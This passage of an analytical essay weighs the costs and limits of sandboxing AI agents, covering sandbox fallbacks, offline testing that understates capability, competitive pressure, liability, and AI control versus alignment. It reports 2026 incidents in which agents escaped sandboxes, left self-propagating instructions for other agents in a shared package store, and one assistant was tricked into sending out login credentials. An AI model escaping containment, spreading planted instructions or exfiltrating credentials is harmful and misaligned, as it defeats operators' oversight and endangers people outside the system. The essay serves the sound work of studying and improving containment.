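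Other drawbacks are harder to remove. Cowork's virtual machine shut out companies' security software, and Anthropic moved the agent outside for reliability. It then also moved out some of Cowork's connectors, the small programs that link Claude to other software. Inside the virtual machine, they were hard to audit and tended to break when the machine was updated, and some had to communicate with databases on the user's computer. Outside, they are treated like any other program a user installs, and administrators have to decide which ones to allow.

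GitLab, which hosts code for companies, had to choose between security and reliability when a sandbox can't start. By default, its agent platform runs the task without the sandbox and logs a warning, but the owner may not notice that the agent is unconfined. Administrators can make the task fail instead, and individual projects can't override that setting. Even then, GitLab can't guarantee isolation for projects that supply their own software environment. Making the task fail seems right for any agent that operators wouldn't knowingly run without a sandbox, but if the sandbox often fails to start, many tasks won't run.

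### What research loses

A strict sandbox can make a system look less capable than it is. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, 30 of which need the internet, and a model solves 80% of tasks when it has the access they require. It would score 80 with internet access but only 56 offline. If its developer applied stronger safeguards to models that scored above 70, relying on the offline score would leave this model with safeguards that were too weak.

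Testers can keep the network closed by putting copies of websites and services inside the sandbox, but building the copies takes time. They must be complete enough for the model to use normally, and realistic enough that it doesn't behave differently because it detects signs of a test. The AI Security Institute avoided this work by leaving the internet open in the test where agents acted against real people. This may have made its results more realistic, but it exposed people outside the test to risk.

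Containment also slows research in less visible ways, because staff have to justify each connection, wait for approvals and investigate false alarms. A group that can run ten experiments a week might manage eight with these checks, and some of the lost experiments could have been about safety. But an incident can stop far more work, as happened with the pauses of 2026, so skipping the checks doesn't necessarily save time.

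Keeping a sandbox's design secret also has drawbacks. In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), James Mickens, one of Guillotine's designers, says OpenAI might understandably not want to publish a detailed description of its sandbox. But he adds that people are more likely to find a system's flaws when more of them examine it, and that without details the public can't fully verify the companies' accounts of what happened. Giving the design to a few independent testers would be a reasonable compromise, as long as they can publish their conclusions.

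### Pressure from competitors

A company may also choose more access than is best overall, because other people bear some of the harm. Suppose the company in the example would pay only $1 million of the $10 million that an incident costs. Monitored internet would then be worth $86,000 a month to the company, and approved sites only $69,000. It would choose monitored internet, even though approved sites would be better overall.

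Competition can have the same effect even if the company pays for all the harm. If a rival offers an agent with monitored internet and some customers leave, the value of the company's approved-sites agent might fall from $70,000 to $45,000. Subtracting expected harm would leave $35,000, compared with the $50,000 the company would still get from offering monitored internet. The company would then have a reason to open the boundary, even though that would be no safer than before.

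Joshua Saxe, the former technical lead for AI security at Meta, describes this pressure in ChinaTalk's interview *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*. He speaks of a "grad student lab" culture in companies whose staff work sixty hours a week to release models. Saxe says the industry knew such escapes could happen and didn't take basic measures to prevent them, though he has no direct knowledge of what happened inside OpenAI. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), an essay from a group that expects AI to develop much like earlier technologies, admits that the group was too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

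The essay proposes making companies liable for what their agents do. In the example, full liability would raise the company's share of the harm back to $10 million, and approved sites would again be its best choice. Liability works less well for catastrophes, since no company could pay for one. The company would also still face pressure from a rival, unless the rival faced the same liability and had to become more cautious too.

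### Whether containment can replace trustworthy goals

According to the same essay, AI safety researchers mostly saw the 2026 incidents as failures of alignment, while cybersecurity practitioners mostly blamed companies for neglecting ordinary security. This disagreement matters for spending because developers can concentrate on better sandboxes only if containment can make a system safe whatever its goals are. Otherwise, they also have to find out how to give systems goals that people can trust.

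The best argument against relying on containment alone is that people build AI systems to use their output. A system on a sealed computer whose output nobody reads would be safe even if it were hostile and vastly more intelligent than humans, but nobody would pay to run it. Once people follow its advice or build what it designs, it can affect the world outside the boundary through them. If its designs are too complicated for anyone to check, their safety depends on what the system is trying to achieve.

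Supporters of AI control, which aims to get useful work from a system even if it is trying to cause harm, reply that people can let only output they can check leave the sandbox. They might accept only source code and have weaker but more trustworthy models search it for hidden flaws and messages to its readers. This could be useful for a long time, because checking code is often easier than writing it. But it stops working when the checkers no longer understand the code well enough to find a carefully hidden flaw.

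Critics add that work narrow enough to check may not be powerful enough to protect anyone from a dangerous system that a less careful developer builds. This objection is serious, but it also applies to alignment. *On the Loose*, an essay about AI agents that operate without an owner, argues that alignment is still unsolved and that nobody could simply impose a solution on every AI company. A developer that makes its own system trustworthy is no better protected from other people's systems than one that contains its own. Both need outside defences, such as more secure computers.

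Another objection is that agents in separate sandboxes can still influence one another. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026) points out that during the July incident, agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another in a shared store of packages, and that those instructions changed what the other agents did. He argues that email and shared documents could play the same role for personal AI assistants. An instruction that took over one assistant could make it pass the instruction to the next, like a computer worm. Green cites evidence from OpenAI that models will pass on instructions that copy themselves, though he knows of no such attack outside experiments.

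Separate copies of the packages would have closed that channel in July, but operators can't separate email in the same way, because an email assistant has to read messages from other people. Operators can scan those messages for hostile instructions and require approval before the assistant sends anything, but these are soft boundaries. Green's argument is therefore most convincing for products whose main purpose is communication.

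Trustworthy goals wouldn't fully solve this problem either. A well-meaning assistant can still be deceived, so even a trustworthy one needs containment. After its exercise with the tricked employee, Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would reliably have kept Claude from sending out the login credentials.

The essay on AI as normal technology argues that extra spending on control would do more good than extra spending on alignment. Its best evidence is that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but companies didn't use them. This neglect wasn't universal, since Anthropic's engineers say that most of their effort to protect the company's agent products went into containment. But the worst incidents of 2026 happened during training and testing, where companies had been less careful.

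This is a good argument for putting additional money into control. It doesn't show that control could keep up with much more capable systems, and the essay calls control an unsolved problem. Its cautious optimism depends on sufficient investment and on companies adopting the results. The success of GPT-5.6-Cyber against ordinary virtual machines suggests that an adequate method can become inadequate within a few model generations.

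Many people who doubt that containment could ever be enough still want better sandboxes. A system's goals may be unpredictable early in training, so even developers with a good method for shaping them need somewhere safe to run the system until the method has worked. They have to finish shaping its goals before it becomes able to escape. Stronger isolation gives them more time, but developers in a hurry will choose a weaker sandbox unless the secure one is easy to set up and pleasant to work in.

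The view that containment should supplement good goals seems the most convincing. Better goals make an incident less likely at every level of access, so operators can safely open more channels. Containment limits the damage if the goals turn out to be worse than expected, and it probably offers the quickest improvements for today's agents. But for a system whose work nobody can check, strict containment without trustworthy goals would mean giving up most of what it could do.
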